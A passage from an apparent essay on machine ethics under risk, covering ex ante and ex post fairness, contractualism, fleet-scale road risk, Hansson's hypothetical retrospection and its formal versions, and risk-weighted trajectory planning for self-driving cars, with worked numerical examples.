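This conflicts with the sure-thing principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the axioms behind expected utility. The principle holds that an option is better overall if it is better whether or not some event happens. Suppose that giving the dose to Ben straight away also spares the survivor a headache. Giving him the dose directly is then better by one headache if the coin would have favoured Ben, and also if it would have favoured Ann, since her survival matters as much as his. By this principle, the robot should not toss the coin. Anyone who agrees with Diamond would still want the robot to toss it, because they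 would think giving Ann a chance matters more than avoiding a headache.

Defenders of Harsanyi reply that a robot built on Diamond's view might never hand over the dose. After Ben wins the toss, the robot could still toss again instead of giving him the dose. If tossing is fairer, it should do so, and so on until both patients die. The robot can avoid this by recording that Ann has already had her chance. But its values then depend on the past as well as on what can still happen, so a planner that considers only the present state and the future would have to store the toss in the state.

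Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, as the appeal to regret did in Allais's puzzle. "Ann dies after a fair toss" and "Ann dies without a chance" can have different values, say −1 and −1.1. The toss then has the higher expected utility. Whether this fits Harsanyi's sum depends on why the second outcome is worse. If being denied a chance is bad for Ann, it belongs in her utility, so the sum can include it. If it is unfair but not bad for anybody, the value of an outcome depends on more than the sum of people's utilities.

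This reply seems the most useful to a designer. It lets the robot toss the coin when the patients' claims are equal, and the extra 0.1 is how much survival the designer would give up for fairness. The robot would still give the dose to Ben if Ann were very unlikely to benefit from it.

### When everyone prefers the gamble

Egalitarians who care about outcomes reject step 1 instead. They prefer splitting the dose to tossing a coin, because splitting never leaves one patient dead and the other alive.

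This preference becomes a problem if the split is slightly less effective. Suppose the batch has only a 45 per cent chance of being strong, so that splitting the dose leads to 1.1 expected deaths. If one unit of average inequality is as bad as 0.2 deaths, the toss scores −1.2 and the split −1.1. The robot therefore splits the dose and lowers each patient's chance of survival from 50 to 45 per cent, which neither patient could want. If Ann and Ben have a child, the split is even worse, because it can leave the child an orphan.

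Egalitarians have a better case when a smaller but equal benefit is available. Suppose two patients are in constant pain. One treatment gives each of them four pain-free hours a day. Another gives ten hours to one patient and none to the other, depending on a gene that the robot cannot test for, and each is equally likely to benefit. Each patient's expected benefit from the second treatment is five hours, so both might prefer it. But an egalitarian robot that knew who had the gene would choose four hours each, whoever it was. It is hard to see why the robot should choose differently just because it does not know which patient will get nothing.

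A defender of the Pareto principle can answer that both patients want the gamble, so a robot that refuses it overrules them for the sake of an equality neither has asked for. This objection is strong when people have understood and accepted the risk, but weaker when a machine infers their consent from an expected value.

*Assessing risky social situations* also finds a tension between aversion to inequality and respect for people's preferences among prospects. It proposes an approach that agrees with ex ante criteria when the risk creates no inequality. For example, if both pain patients had the same gene, the treatment would give ten hours to both or to neither, so an egalitarian would have no reason to overrule their preference for the gamble.

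### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists reach the same division by a different argument. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh a serious one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism illustrates the view's problem with risk through the example of Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits all his life from his own and other people's driving. A careful driver then kills him while he is walking his dog. Looking back, Bob has a stronger objection to driving than anybody has to a ban, since no inconvenience is as bad as an early death. In a large population, nearly every useful activity eventually kills someone, so ex post contractualism seems to forbid them all.

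Ex ante contractualists instead consider what Bob could have objected to beforehand. He had no reasonable objection then, because his risk was tiny and his benefits were large. Scanlon favoured ex post justification in his 1998 book, but most contractualists, including Rahul Kumar, Johann Frick and Scanlon himself, now favour the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

The ex ante view tends to permit whatever a utilitarian would permit when everyone has the same risks and benefits, but it may forbid too much when these differ between people. In an example that Kumar developed from Elizabeth Ashford's work, Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life, lives under a flight path and is killed by falling debris. Even before the accident, air travel put him at risk and gave him no benefit, so on this view he could object to all of it. One answer is that Jeb does benefit from a wider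 principle that lets people live by their own values, even if some ways of life slightly endanger others. This is better than dismissing him as eccentric, but a principle that wide could excuse almost any small risk.

Two policies from the philosopher Frances Kamm suggest that prospects are not all that matters. One lets ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. The other forbids an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept speeding but not the ban on braking, although the numbers are the same. James Lenman therefore combines ex ante and ex post evaluation. Everyone can agree in advance to a policy that will kill some pedestrians, but this does not oblige a particular pedestrian to die. The German Ethics Commission also relies on agreement in advance when it permits programming cars to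 reduce the number of injuries. Under Lenman's view, a robot ambulance could speed to save its five patients and then have to brake for one pedestrian, letting all five die.

A case from Sophia Reibetanz is a problem for views that give prospects this much weight. A hundred workers are in a field with one unexploded mine, which will seriously injure one of them. Only Z can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

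| | Z's pneumonia | The mine |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expected loss to one person | 1 | 0.1 |
| Largest actual loss to one person | 1 | 10 |
| Total loss | 1 | 10 |

If we judge complaints by people's prospects, Z has the strongest one and may leave the mine alone. But if a map showed which worker would step on the mine, that worker's expected loss would rise to 10, and Z would have to help. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about people's identity. His alternative counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

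Barbara Fried doubts that contractualists can repair their theory. According to *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, moving to expected outcomes removes the paradox that an act's wrongness depends on its consequences, but creates other problems that confine the theory to a few stylised cases. Steuwer finds it unhelpful to frame the whole debate as one between prospects and outcomes. One reason to sympathise is that a decision-maker has to choose before the actual outcome occurs, so even an ex post theory needs a way to weigh merely possible complaints.

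People's ability to avoid a risk can also matter. Kumar discusses officials who must remove hazardous waste. If they warn the public, more people will suffer lung damage than if they work in secret, but everyone hurt will have ignored the warnings. Secrecy would give no one the chance to stay indoors. Kumar thinks only the warnings are defensible, whereas a machine that merely counted injuries would choose secrecy. Kumar's argument is that everyone has reason not to want officials to hide information from them.

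### What an exposed person gets in return

Hansson requires that exposure to a risk be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This condition judges risks by the whole practice rather than by single acts, which explains why Jeb's case is difficult. He gains nothing from aircraft, but he may gain from a society in which people accept small risks from one another.

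Suppose delivery robots serve 800 of a town's 1,000 residents. A blind man who never orders anything is five times as likely as others to be knocked over. The robots' total benefits may outweigh the injuries they cause, and his risk may still be far below any limit on the risk to one person. Hansson's condition depends on what he gets in return. The operator could slow the robots down when they detect a white cane, or offer him a service he wants.

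Whether a system is "to his advantage" depends on what it is compared with. The man may be better off with shared pavements and delivery robots than with no shared pavements at all, yet worse off than with slower robots. Almost any system passes if it only has to be better for him than no shared pavements, but hardly any passes if it has to be the best possible one for him, because other people have claims too. How far the operator must go therefore depends on what counts as "equitable", which the condition does not define.

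Compensation after an injury is another way to give something back. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism does not adequately account for it. If the risk was already justified to the man, it is not obvious why the operator owes him anything more when a robot breaks his hip, though most people would think the operator does.

Agreement might also justify a risk. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, take from Hansson the idea that a risk is acceptable if a consensus supports it, and suggest training driving software on the judgments of a representative sample. But such a sample contains many passengers and few people in Jeb's position, so its average answer could favour a policy that the people most exposed to the risk would reject.

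### One rule in a million vehicles

The same software can control a whole fleet of vehicles, so its rules can affect far more people than one driver's habits do. Suppose a rule gives each vehicle a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone in a year. One vehicle has a 99.95 per cent chance of killing nobody in fifty years. A fleet of a million vehicles kills ten people a year on average, and the chance of at least one death in a year is 99.995 per cent if the risks are independent.

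In a country of ten million people, each person's annual risk from the fleet is still only about one in a million. Perhaps nobody has a serious complaint ex ante, when only the risk is known, but somebody will almost certainly have one ex post, when the outcome is known. The designer therefore cannot defend the rule by hoping that nothing will happen, as the owner of a single car might.

Krügel and Uhl credit the term "statistical trolleys" to *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019). *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) explains that in this version of the trolley problem, the trade-off between lives appears only when billions of decisions about minor risks add up over millions of miles. For example, a car driving between a truck and a cyclist shifts a little risk from one to the other whenever it changes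 position.

Awad and colleagues compare two programs with conventional cars. The table adds the assumption that nine million people travel by car and one million by bicycle.

| | Conventional cars | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers killed | 80 | 15 | 1 |
| Cyclists killed | 20 | 5 | 19 |
| Total killed | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Risk per million passengers | 8.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Risk per million cyclists | 20 | 5 | 19 |

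Both programs lower everyone's risk, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours either of them over conventional cars. It does not rank A against B, since passengers do better under B and cyclists under A. The programs tie on total deaths and on an ex post measure of inequality that ignores who is who, because 20 people die and everyone else lives under both. Only a comparison of people's risks favours A. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) includes such a comparison as a term for equality between road users' risks.

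The case for A is stronger because cyclists endanger other people less than cars do. Unlike a measure of inequality, Hansson's condition can take this into account. But if B killed only 17 cyclists, choosing A for the sake of fairness would result in two more deaths, and the designer would have to decide whether a fairer distribution of risk justifies them.

Unfairness can arise even if no engineer intends it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes an automated vehicle between a large truck and a small car. The vehicle keeps closer to the car to maximise overall safety, since a crash with the car would presumably be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers. Human drivers' different habits may partly cancel out, but an automated fleet makes the same adjustment every time.

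The usual way of valuing safety does not account for this shift. Officials use the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, given as $9.4 million, to help decide which improvements to make, and it treats all lives as equivalent, whoever is at risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* points out that the figure does not mean someone may pay $9.4 million and then legally kill another person.

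Shared software can also link people's fates, as splitting the antidote does. A fleet might be harmless in most years but have a 1 per cent chance each year of a shared fault that kills 1,000 people. It kills ten people a year on average, as the earlier fleet does, and each person's risk can be the same. The two fleets are then equal under any rule based only on total expected deaths or on each person's risk. A designer who thinks a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths has to value whole outcomes. The designer might release each update to a few vehicles first, which makes a disaster less likely but places the early risk on people who live where those vehicles drive.

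## Judging a choice from each of its possible outcomes

Suppose the shared fault occurs and the fleet kills 1,000 people in one year. The operator could say that its fleet had the lowest expected number of deaths and that the calculation had included the possibility of such a disaster. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, observes that companies seldom say this after an accident. They admit they should have done more, or they blame someone else. Investigators ask how to avoid a similar accident, not whether this one was defensible in an expected-utility calculation. Hansson calls expected utility unstable because it looks much less satisfactory once the accident has happened. This doesn't prove the calculation wrong, since people may judge badly after a disaster, but it suggests a test to apply beforehand.

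### Looking back before choosing

In hypothetical retrospection, a decision-maker imagines that one possible outcome has happened, asks whether the decision was morally acceptable, and then does the same for the other important outcomes. She may use only the information available when she made the decision. Someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, yet still have decided correctly. The decision-maker also judges by her present values, not values she might acquire later.

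A person can defend a choice under one outcome by pointing to the other possible outcomes. In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If no fire breaks out, the owner can still defend the alarm because it would have saved lives in a fire. If there is a fire, the owner may regret not buying a sprinkler system as well, but can reply that a fire was unlikely and that the system's cost would have ruled out other investments.

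The care robot's designers would consider whether they could defend its choice at the bathroom door after each of the four outcomes. If the robot stayed out and the woman lay on the floor for forty minutes, they would have to defend leaving her there despite a one-in-ten chance that she had fallen. If it went in and found her in the shower, they could justify the intrusion by that same chance. The second choice is easier to defend, so the robot should go in. If the chance of a fall were one in a million, they could defend staying out even if she had fallen, whereas under maximin the robot would still go in.

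Hansson's rule is to choose an option that is acceptable from every viewpoint. If there is none, let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v. The decision-maker then chooses the option whose highest value of f is lowest. This resembles maximin, but each value of f already takes the probabilities into account. In practice, the decision-maker looks, for each option, for the outcome in which it would be hardest to defend. The decision-maker should also compare the options over the same period. Someone choosing between 10,000 euros next month and a lottery ticket that pays out in a year should look back on either choice from a year ahead.

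This approach treats probabilities as arguments rather than fixed weights. Suppose a seat-belt law would reduce annual road deaths from 400 to 300. A government that rejected the law would have to look back on about 100 additional deaths, which is a strong argument for the law. Hansson thinks this argument works because there are enough accidents for chance to even out, and that it does not apply to a one-off decision. He also holds that people have more moral freedom when the probabilities are doubtful. If solid evidence gives one drug an 80 per cent chance of curing a patient and another 70 per cent, a doctor probably has to prescribe the first. If the evidence for both figures is weak, she has a stronger case for being free to choose either drug.

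An obvious objection is that imagining the future adds nothing, since the decision-maker still uses only what she knows and values now. Hansson answers that imagining an accident in detail makes people think more seriously and can change their conclusion. This is plausible for people, although a vivid accident can also make them too cautious. It is a weak reason to build the procedure into a machine, which doesn't need a vivid description of an accident to give it the right weight. The procedure is justified for machines only if it improves their choices or helps explain them.

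### Turning hindsight into arguments

Hansson gives no method for calculating f. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* replaces f with a set of arguments, one for each possible outcome. Each argument has the form "it was acceptable to choose this option, which led to this outcome with this probability."

Arguments for different options can attack each other. Let x be a possible outcome of option a, and y a possible outcome of option b. The argument from x attacks the argument from y if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

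1. Did y violate a moral principle that x did not?
2. Was b more likely than a to violate that principle?

For utility, the questions are whether x has more utility than y and whether a had more expected utility than b. A yes to the first means there is something to regret, and a yes to the second means the decision-maker could have foreseen it. A successful attack is called negative retrospection. An option's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes that are not successfully attacked, and the machine chooses the option with the highest acceptability.

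The test case is a university library system. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which means using the other students' data without permission, or ignore this information. If it recommends the book, there is a 60 per cent chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 70 per cent with the book and 30 per cent without, so a recommendation raises the student's overall chance of passing from 30 to 54 per cent. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the other students find out.

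| What counts | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |
| Others finding out, −1, with priority over passing, +1 | −0.05, then 0.54 | 0, then 0.30 | ignore |
| Passing, +1, and a ban on misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | ignore |

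In the last row, every outcome of recommending the book breaks the ban, so recommending it has an acceptability of 0. Ignoring the book has an acceptability of 0.3, because the student fails with a probability of 0.7 and would have had a better chance with the book. The system therefore ignores the book, although neither option is fully acceptable. The fourth row uses utility classes, which give one kind of value lexical priority over another. The paper acknowledges that the higher class then prevails however unlikely it is.

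The first three results were inevitable, because when utility is the only theory, the procedure always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. No argument can attack that option, since the second question requires the attacker's option to have a higher expected utility. Any option with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome worse than the best outcome of the top option, so it is always attacked. In this case the procedure has every difficulty of expected value, including tiny probabilities of vast stakes. Its answer can differ from that of expected utility only when there are several theories or the utilities have ranked classes.

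### Whether Hal should steal the insulin

The library system makes a single choice. Kolker and colleagues extend the procedure to plans with several steps, using a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of a sequence of choices under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition. A policy specifies an action for every state and time. A planner that maximises expected reward works backwards from the last step with the formula

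V(s, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)],

where V(s, t) is the best expected total from state s at time t onwards, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The example is a dilemma from the philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will get more in two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. Each hour he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying. If he steals the insulin, either of them may still die. Each death has a utility of −10.

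| Policy and outcome | Probability | Utility | Theory behind the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait: Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | none |
| Wait: Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | utility |
| Wait: Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | utility |
| Steal: both live | 0.60 | 0 | ban on stealing |
| Steal: only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | ban on stealing |
| Steal: only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | ban on stealing |
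| Steal: both die | 0.10 | −20 | ban on stealing |

Stealing has an expected utility of 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.10 × (−20) = −5. Waiting two hours has a 0.84 chance of death, so its expected utility is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Hal could also wait an hour and steal if he is still alive, which gives 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. A planner that maximizes only expected utility therefore selects stealing at once.

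Kolker and colleagues add an absolute ban on stealing and rank it equally with utility. They define an option's non-acceptability as the probability that it leads to negative retrospection. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84, because the outcome in which both people live after a theft is better than the two outcomes in which Hal dies. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 1, because every outcome involves a theft that waiting would have avoided, so Hal should wait.

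The designers can also rank one theory above the other. An attack then fails if a higher-ranked theory prefers the option under attack. If utility ranks higher, the ban no longer counts against stealing, so stealing scores 0 and Hal steals. If the ban ranks higher, waiting scores 0 and Hal waits, as he did when the theories had equal rank.

The scores of 0.84 and 1 match the paper's diagram of the case but not its formula. The formula multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on it. The paper treats this as equivalent to the probability of negative retrospection, but the two differ here because each of the three outcomes of waiting attacks all four outcomes of stealing. The formula therefore gives stealing a score of 3, while waiting still scores 0.84.

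Both readings favour waiting here, but counting attacks makes the verdict depend on how finely the designers describe the outcomes. Suppose they divide "both live" into four outcomes with slightly different utilities, according to how upset Carla is. Each outcome in which Hal dies waiting is then attacked four times instead of once. Waiting now scores 4 × 0.84 = 3.36 and stealing still scores 3, so Hal steals. Adding up probabilities avoids this problem, and the 2023 algorithm did so by marking each outcome as attacked only once.

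### A longer version of the case

Kolker and colleagues also ran their planner on a more detailed version, in which the new insulin arrives after 200 minutes and Hal can act every ten minutes. At each step without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying. Carla has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step if he has taken hers. He may be arrested on the way to her house. He can also leave money, and a large sum has a 70 per cent chance of covering the cost of the insulin. The theories now treat Hal's welfare and Carla's separately.

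| Theories | Hal's policy | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the ban, equal | steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
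| Hal's welfare and a ban on theft without compensation, then Carla's welfare | steal and leave a large sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |
| Carla's welfare, within a budget | risk stealing | −18.39 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Carla's welfare and the ban, within a budget | risk stealing | −18.39 | −0.77 | 0 |

The paper suggests that the 0.109 in the first row comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But an attack on Hal's behalf would need a policy with a better expected result for him, and the score of 0 in the third row implies that no such policy exists. The attacks must therefore concern harm to Carla.

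In the fourth row, Hal steals even though the ban has equal rank, the opposite of the result in the two-hour case. This is probably because he often dies or is arrested before he reaches the insulin, and the ban can only attack outcomes in which he takes it. Kolker and colleagues attribute the lower score in the fifth row to compensation. But Carla's welfare also moves to second place in that row, and that change was enough to reduce the score from 0.109 to 0 without any compensation. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of paying her.

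The last two rows add a practical goal, getting the insulin, and a limit on expected cost. Kolker and colleagues want a limit because a system that manages a firm's investments might otherwise keep donating to charity until the firm is bankrupt. The planner removes policies that exceed the limit before it compares the rest on moral grounds, and here that removes every policy that never obtains the insulin. All the remaining policies carry some risk of theft, so the ban cannot favour one over another, and theft gets a perfect score. By the reported figures, the chosen policy is also worse for both Hal and Carla than waiting at home. Baum, Hermanns and Speith's hospital robot applies the moral filter first instead.

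Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. However, the procedure compares all possible histories, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kolker and colleagues recommend the procedure for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### What non-acceptability leaves out

The procedure's main advantage is that it needs no common scale for different theories. Multiplying all of Hal's and Carla's utilities by 1,000 would not change which outcomes are better or which option has the higher expected utility, so every attack would stay the same. Rescaling therefore cannot reverse a choice here, whereas multiplying one view's numbers by ten reversed the care robot's choice when it averaged over a harm view and a dignity view.

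But the procedure needs no scale only because it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose Carla has plenty of insulin, so stealing some would certainly save Hal and harm nobody. Waiting still scores 0.84 and stealing 1, so Hal waits. If waiting meant certain death for him and a thousand others, the two options would only tie. In the third library test, the expected utilities were almost equal, at 0.29 and 0.30, yet ignoring the book had an acceptability of 1 and recommending it only about 0.51.

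Hansson's own rule doesn't have this defect, because f measures how serious a violation is. If one option has a 1 per cent chance of an indefensible disaster and another is certain to break a promise about something minor, Hansson's rule can favour breaking the promise. Under the formal version, the disaster adds only 0.01 to the first option's score, while the broken promise gives the second a score of 1.

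The ban also applies differently in the two critical questions. For the first, only outcomes that include a theft violate it. For the second, a policy violates it if theft has any positive probability, as in the strictest treatment of absolute prohibitions. Waiting an hour and then stealing has only a 40 per cent chance of theft, because Hal may die first, but it violates the ban just as stealing at once does. The 2023 version compares the probabilities of a violation, so it could rank the policy with the smaller risk higher.

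Equal ranking can also make the ban too weak. Suppose a delivery robot's utility measures only speed, and a separate rule bans killing. A shortcut saves a minute but has a 10 per cent chance of killing somebody, while the longer route is safe. The shortcut scores 0.1, since only one outcome in ten breaks the ban. The longer route scores 1, because it is always slower. The robot takes the shortcut because its score is lower. Its designers could prevent this by ranking the ban first, but then no benefit could justify even a tiny risk of killing. The ranking therefore determines whether the ban can be traded against utility or has absolute priority, and the procedure offers little in between.

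Another claimed advantage of the procedure is that it always returns an option, even if every option is flawed. A machine needs this in an emergency, and a score above 0 at least indicates that the machine faces a dilemma. The arguments also provide a record that an inquiry could reproduce. However, the two endpoint-based versions leave out part of what Hansson wanted to judge. A machine that makes someone unhappy and later compensates them may end in an acceptable state, but how it got there still matters. The 2023 paper raises this problem and leaves it for later work.

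### How other planners handle probability

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the machine's task separate from its ethics. Their planner looks for the policy that performs the task best among those that satisfy a moral principle. They offer three principles, loosely based on moral theories:

- The policy must have zero probability of entering a forbidden state.
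- The expected total penalty for neglecting duties must not exceed a set tolerance.
- Every action must match something a moral exemplar did in the same state.

The first principle works in their driving simulation because the forbidden states concern the car's own speed, which it controls. If "a pedestrian is injured" were a forbidden state, almost no policy would pass. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider the design. That advice is useful before the machine starts work, but it gives the machine no way to choose during an emergency.

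The second principle allows some risk. If a death carries a penalty of 10 and a theft a penalty of 3, the expected penalty is 8.4 for waiting and 8 for stealing. With a tolerance of 7, neither policy passes; with 8.2, only stealing does; with 9, both pass, and the choice between them depends on the task. The penalties put deaths and thefts on a common scale, which Kolker and colleagues avoid doing. Averaging also ignores how violations are distributed, so a policy with a one-in-ten chance of ten violations passes whenever a policy with one certain violation does.

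In three simulated journeys, Svegliato and colleagues measured how much each principle worsened the car's performance compared with driving without any ethics. The loss was 15 to 20 per cent when high speeds were forbidden, 16 to 24 per cent with a tolerance of 3 for neglected duties, and 7 to 19 per cent with a tolerance of 9. It reached 94 per cent when the car imitated drivers who avoided highways and crowded places. The researchers also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program a limit of one expected violation. When the experts wrote the limit as a separate principle, they all succeeded, taking 24 minutes on average. When they had to change the rewards instead, they took 45 minutes on average, and most of the resulting policies either broke the limit or were needlessly slow.

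As Kolker and colleagues describe it, Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method adds penalties and praise to a learning agent's ordinary rewards, adjusts them until the agent learns to behave ethically, and judges uncertain outcomes by their expected value. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a related method called ethical embedding, which gives moral value the smallest weight that guarantees that every optimal policy has the highest possible moral value. For example, if one policy has a task value of 10 and an expected moral value of −0.1, and another has 4 and 0, the weight must exceed 60 for the second to score higher. Between policies, this amounts to giving expected moral value lexical priority over task value.

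In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) represent the moral values that each decision promotes or betrays. Their agent can also repair the effects of earlier decisions. The agent gives avoiding harm lexical priority over doing good, whereas ethical embedding puts morality as a whole above the task.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) uses voting to settle disagreements between moral theories. Each theory has a limited budget of votes to use over time, and more credible theories have more influence. Unlike a ranking, this allows votes to be saved for the choices that matter most under each theory. But the method requires each theory's preferences to be expressed as numerical utilities and averaged over outcomes, which suits utilitarianism better than a theory that only permits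 or forbids actions.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that a policy isn't moral just because it maximises expected reward, since the reward may not measure anything moral. This objection applies to every planner that relies on rewards, however carefully it handles probability.

*Bounded Morality* (2026) treats moral theories as ways of evaluating a sequence of states. Utilitarianism adds up utility over time, deontology rules out some actions, and contractualism uses the utility of the worst-off person. These definitions apply to the single sequence that a policy produces, so a designer who faces uncertain outcomes must still decide whether to average before or after finding the worst-off person. Suppose Hal had only a 30 per cent chance of dying if he waited. If the planner first averages each person's utility across the outcomes, the lowest expected utility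 is −3 if Hal waits and −2.5 if he steals, so stealing ranks higher under the contractualist rule. If the planner instead finds the worst-off person's utility in each outcome and then averages, waiting scores −3 and stealing −4, so waiting ranks higher.

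## Risk in the path planning of self-driving cars

A self-driving car chooses a new path several times a second, so its software needs a quick way to compare the paths open to it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a planner that compares them mainly by the risk each one poses to the road users nearby. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp developed it at the Technical University of Munich. The planner repeats four steps:

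1. Generate many possible trajectories, each of which fixes the car's position and speed at every moment, and calculate every road user's risk under each one.
2. Sort the trajectories into levels of validity. A fully valid trajectory is one that the car can physically follow and whose risk stays below a set limit.
3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory at the highest level available.
4. Start driving along the trajectory with the lowest cost, then plan again.

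*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) tested a version that plans two seconds ahead and repeats these steps every tenth of a second.

### Estimating the risk to each person

Each trajectory is an option, and each road user's risk under it is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm the collision would do to that road user, from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm).

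To find p, a neural network predicts each road user's future position as a normal distribution around the most likely path. The planner then calculates how much of that distribution overlaps the space the car will occupy. This covers uncertainty about what other people will do, but not sensor errors. If this planner had mistaken the pedestrian in the Arizona collision for a vehicle, as the test car's software at first did, it would have estimated her injuries as if a car body protected her. Geisslinger also points out that the normal distribution assigns some probability to places off the road, which makes collisions on the road look less likely than they are.

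To find H, the planner first estimates how abruptly a collision would change a road user's speed. For road user A, hit by B, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5, who weighs 100 kg including the bicycle. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. The harm is then

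H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The constants come from American crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The value of c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. H is the estimated probability of an injury of at least level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard measure of severity. The risk of colliding with a given road user changes from moment to moment, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H within the two seconds.

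### What the harm scale leaves out

A badly broken leg and a death can both count as an injury of level 3 or above. The planner's designers deliberately avoided ranking death against lifelong disability. But the planner treats two collisions with the same H as equally bad even if one is more likely to kill. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) reply in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that a car cannot predict whether a crash will kill or only seriously injure someone. This is true of a single crash, but they also cite evidence that deaths become more likely as speed rises, and a harm scale could include that.

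The car also cannot detect how many people are inside another vehicle. The planner therefore counts road users rather than people, so a full bus counts as much as a car with only a driver. The planner ignores animals and damage to property. Older people are more easily injured, but the planner also ignores age because the German Ethics Commission's rules forbid distinguishing people by personal features.

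One adjustment to the crash data was a moral choice. In the records, a crash on the driver's side is worse than the same crash on the passenger side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger gave both sides the same value to avoid a bias against front-seat passengers. If most cars carry only a driver, this adjustment will probably cause a few extra injuries.

### Dividing the risk

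When valid trajectories are available, the planner adds costs for risk, comfort and travel time. The cost for risk is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where each w is a weight. The preprint prints J_B instead of J_R at the end, which would cancel the first term and leave out responsibility altogether. The four costs are:

- J_B, the average risk per road user, which the designers name after Bayes.
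- J_E, the average difference in risk between two road users.
- J_M, the greatest harm that any road user might suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R, the risk for which road users are themselves responsible.

J_B and J_E are ex ante measures, because the planner calculates each person's expected harm before adding up or comparing these harms across people. J_M leaves out the probabilities and depends only on the worst possible result.

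Suppose the car is about to pass between a truck and a cyclist. It can pass quickly and leave the cyclist a wide gap, or pass slowly and leave a narrow one. The passenger's risk comes from the truck, and nobody is responsible for the situation.

| | Fast, wide gap | Slow, narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0030 | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0020 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018 | 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0040 |
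| Average risk, J_B | 0.0024 | 0.0030 |
| Difference in risk, J_E | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |
| Greatest harm, J_M (with γ = 1) | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The fast pass has the lower average risk and the smaller inequality, but the slow pass has the lower maximum harm. With equal weights, the car passes slowly and more than doubles the cyclist's risk. Harms are much larger numbers than risks because they are not multiplied by a small probability. The maximin term therefore determines the choice unless its weight is below 0.28 per cent of each of the other two weights.

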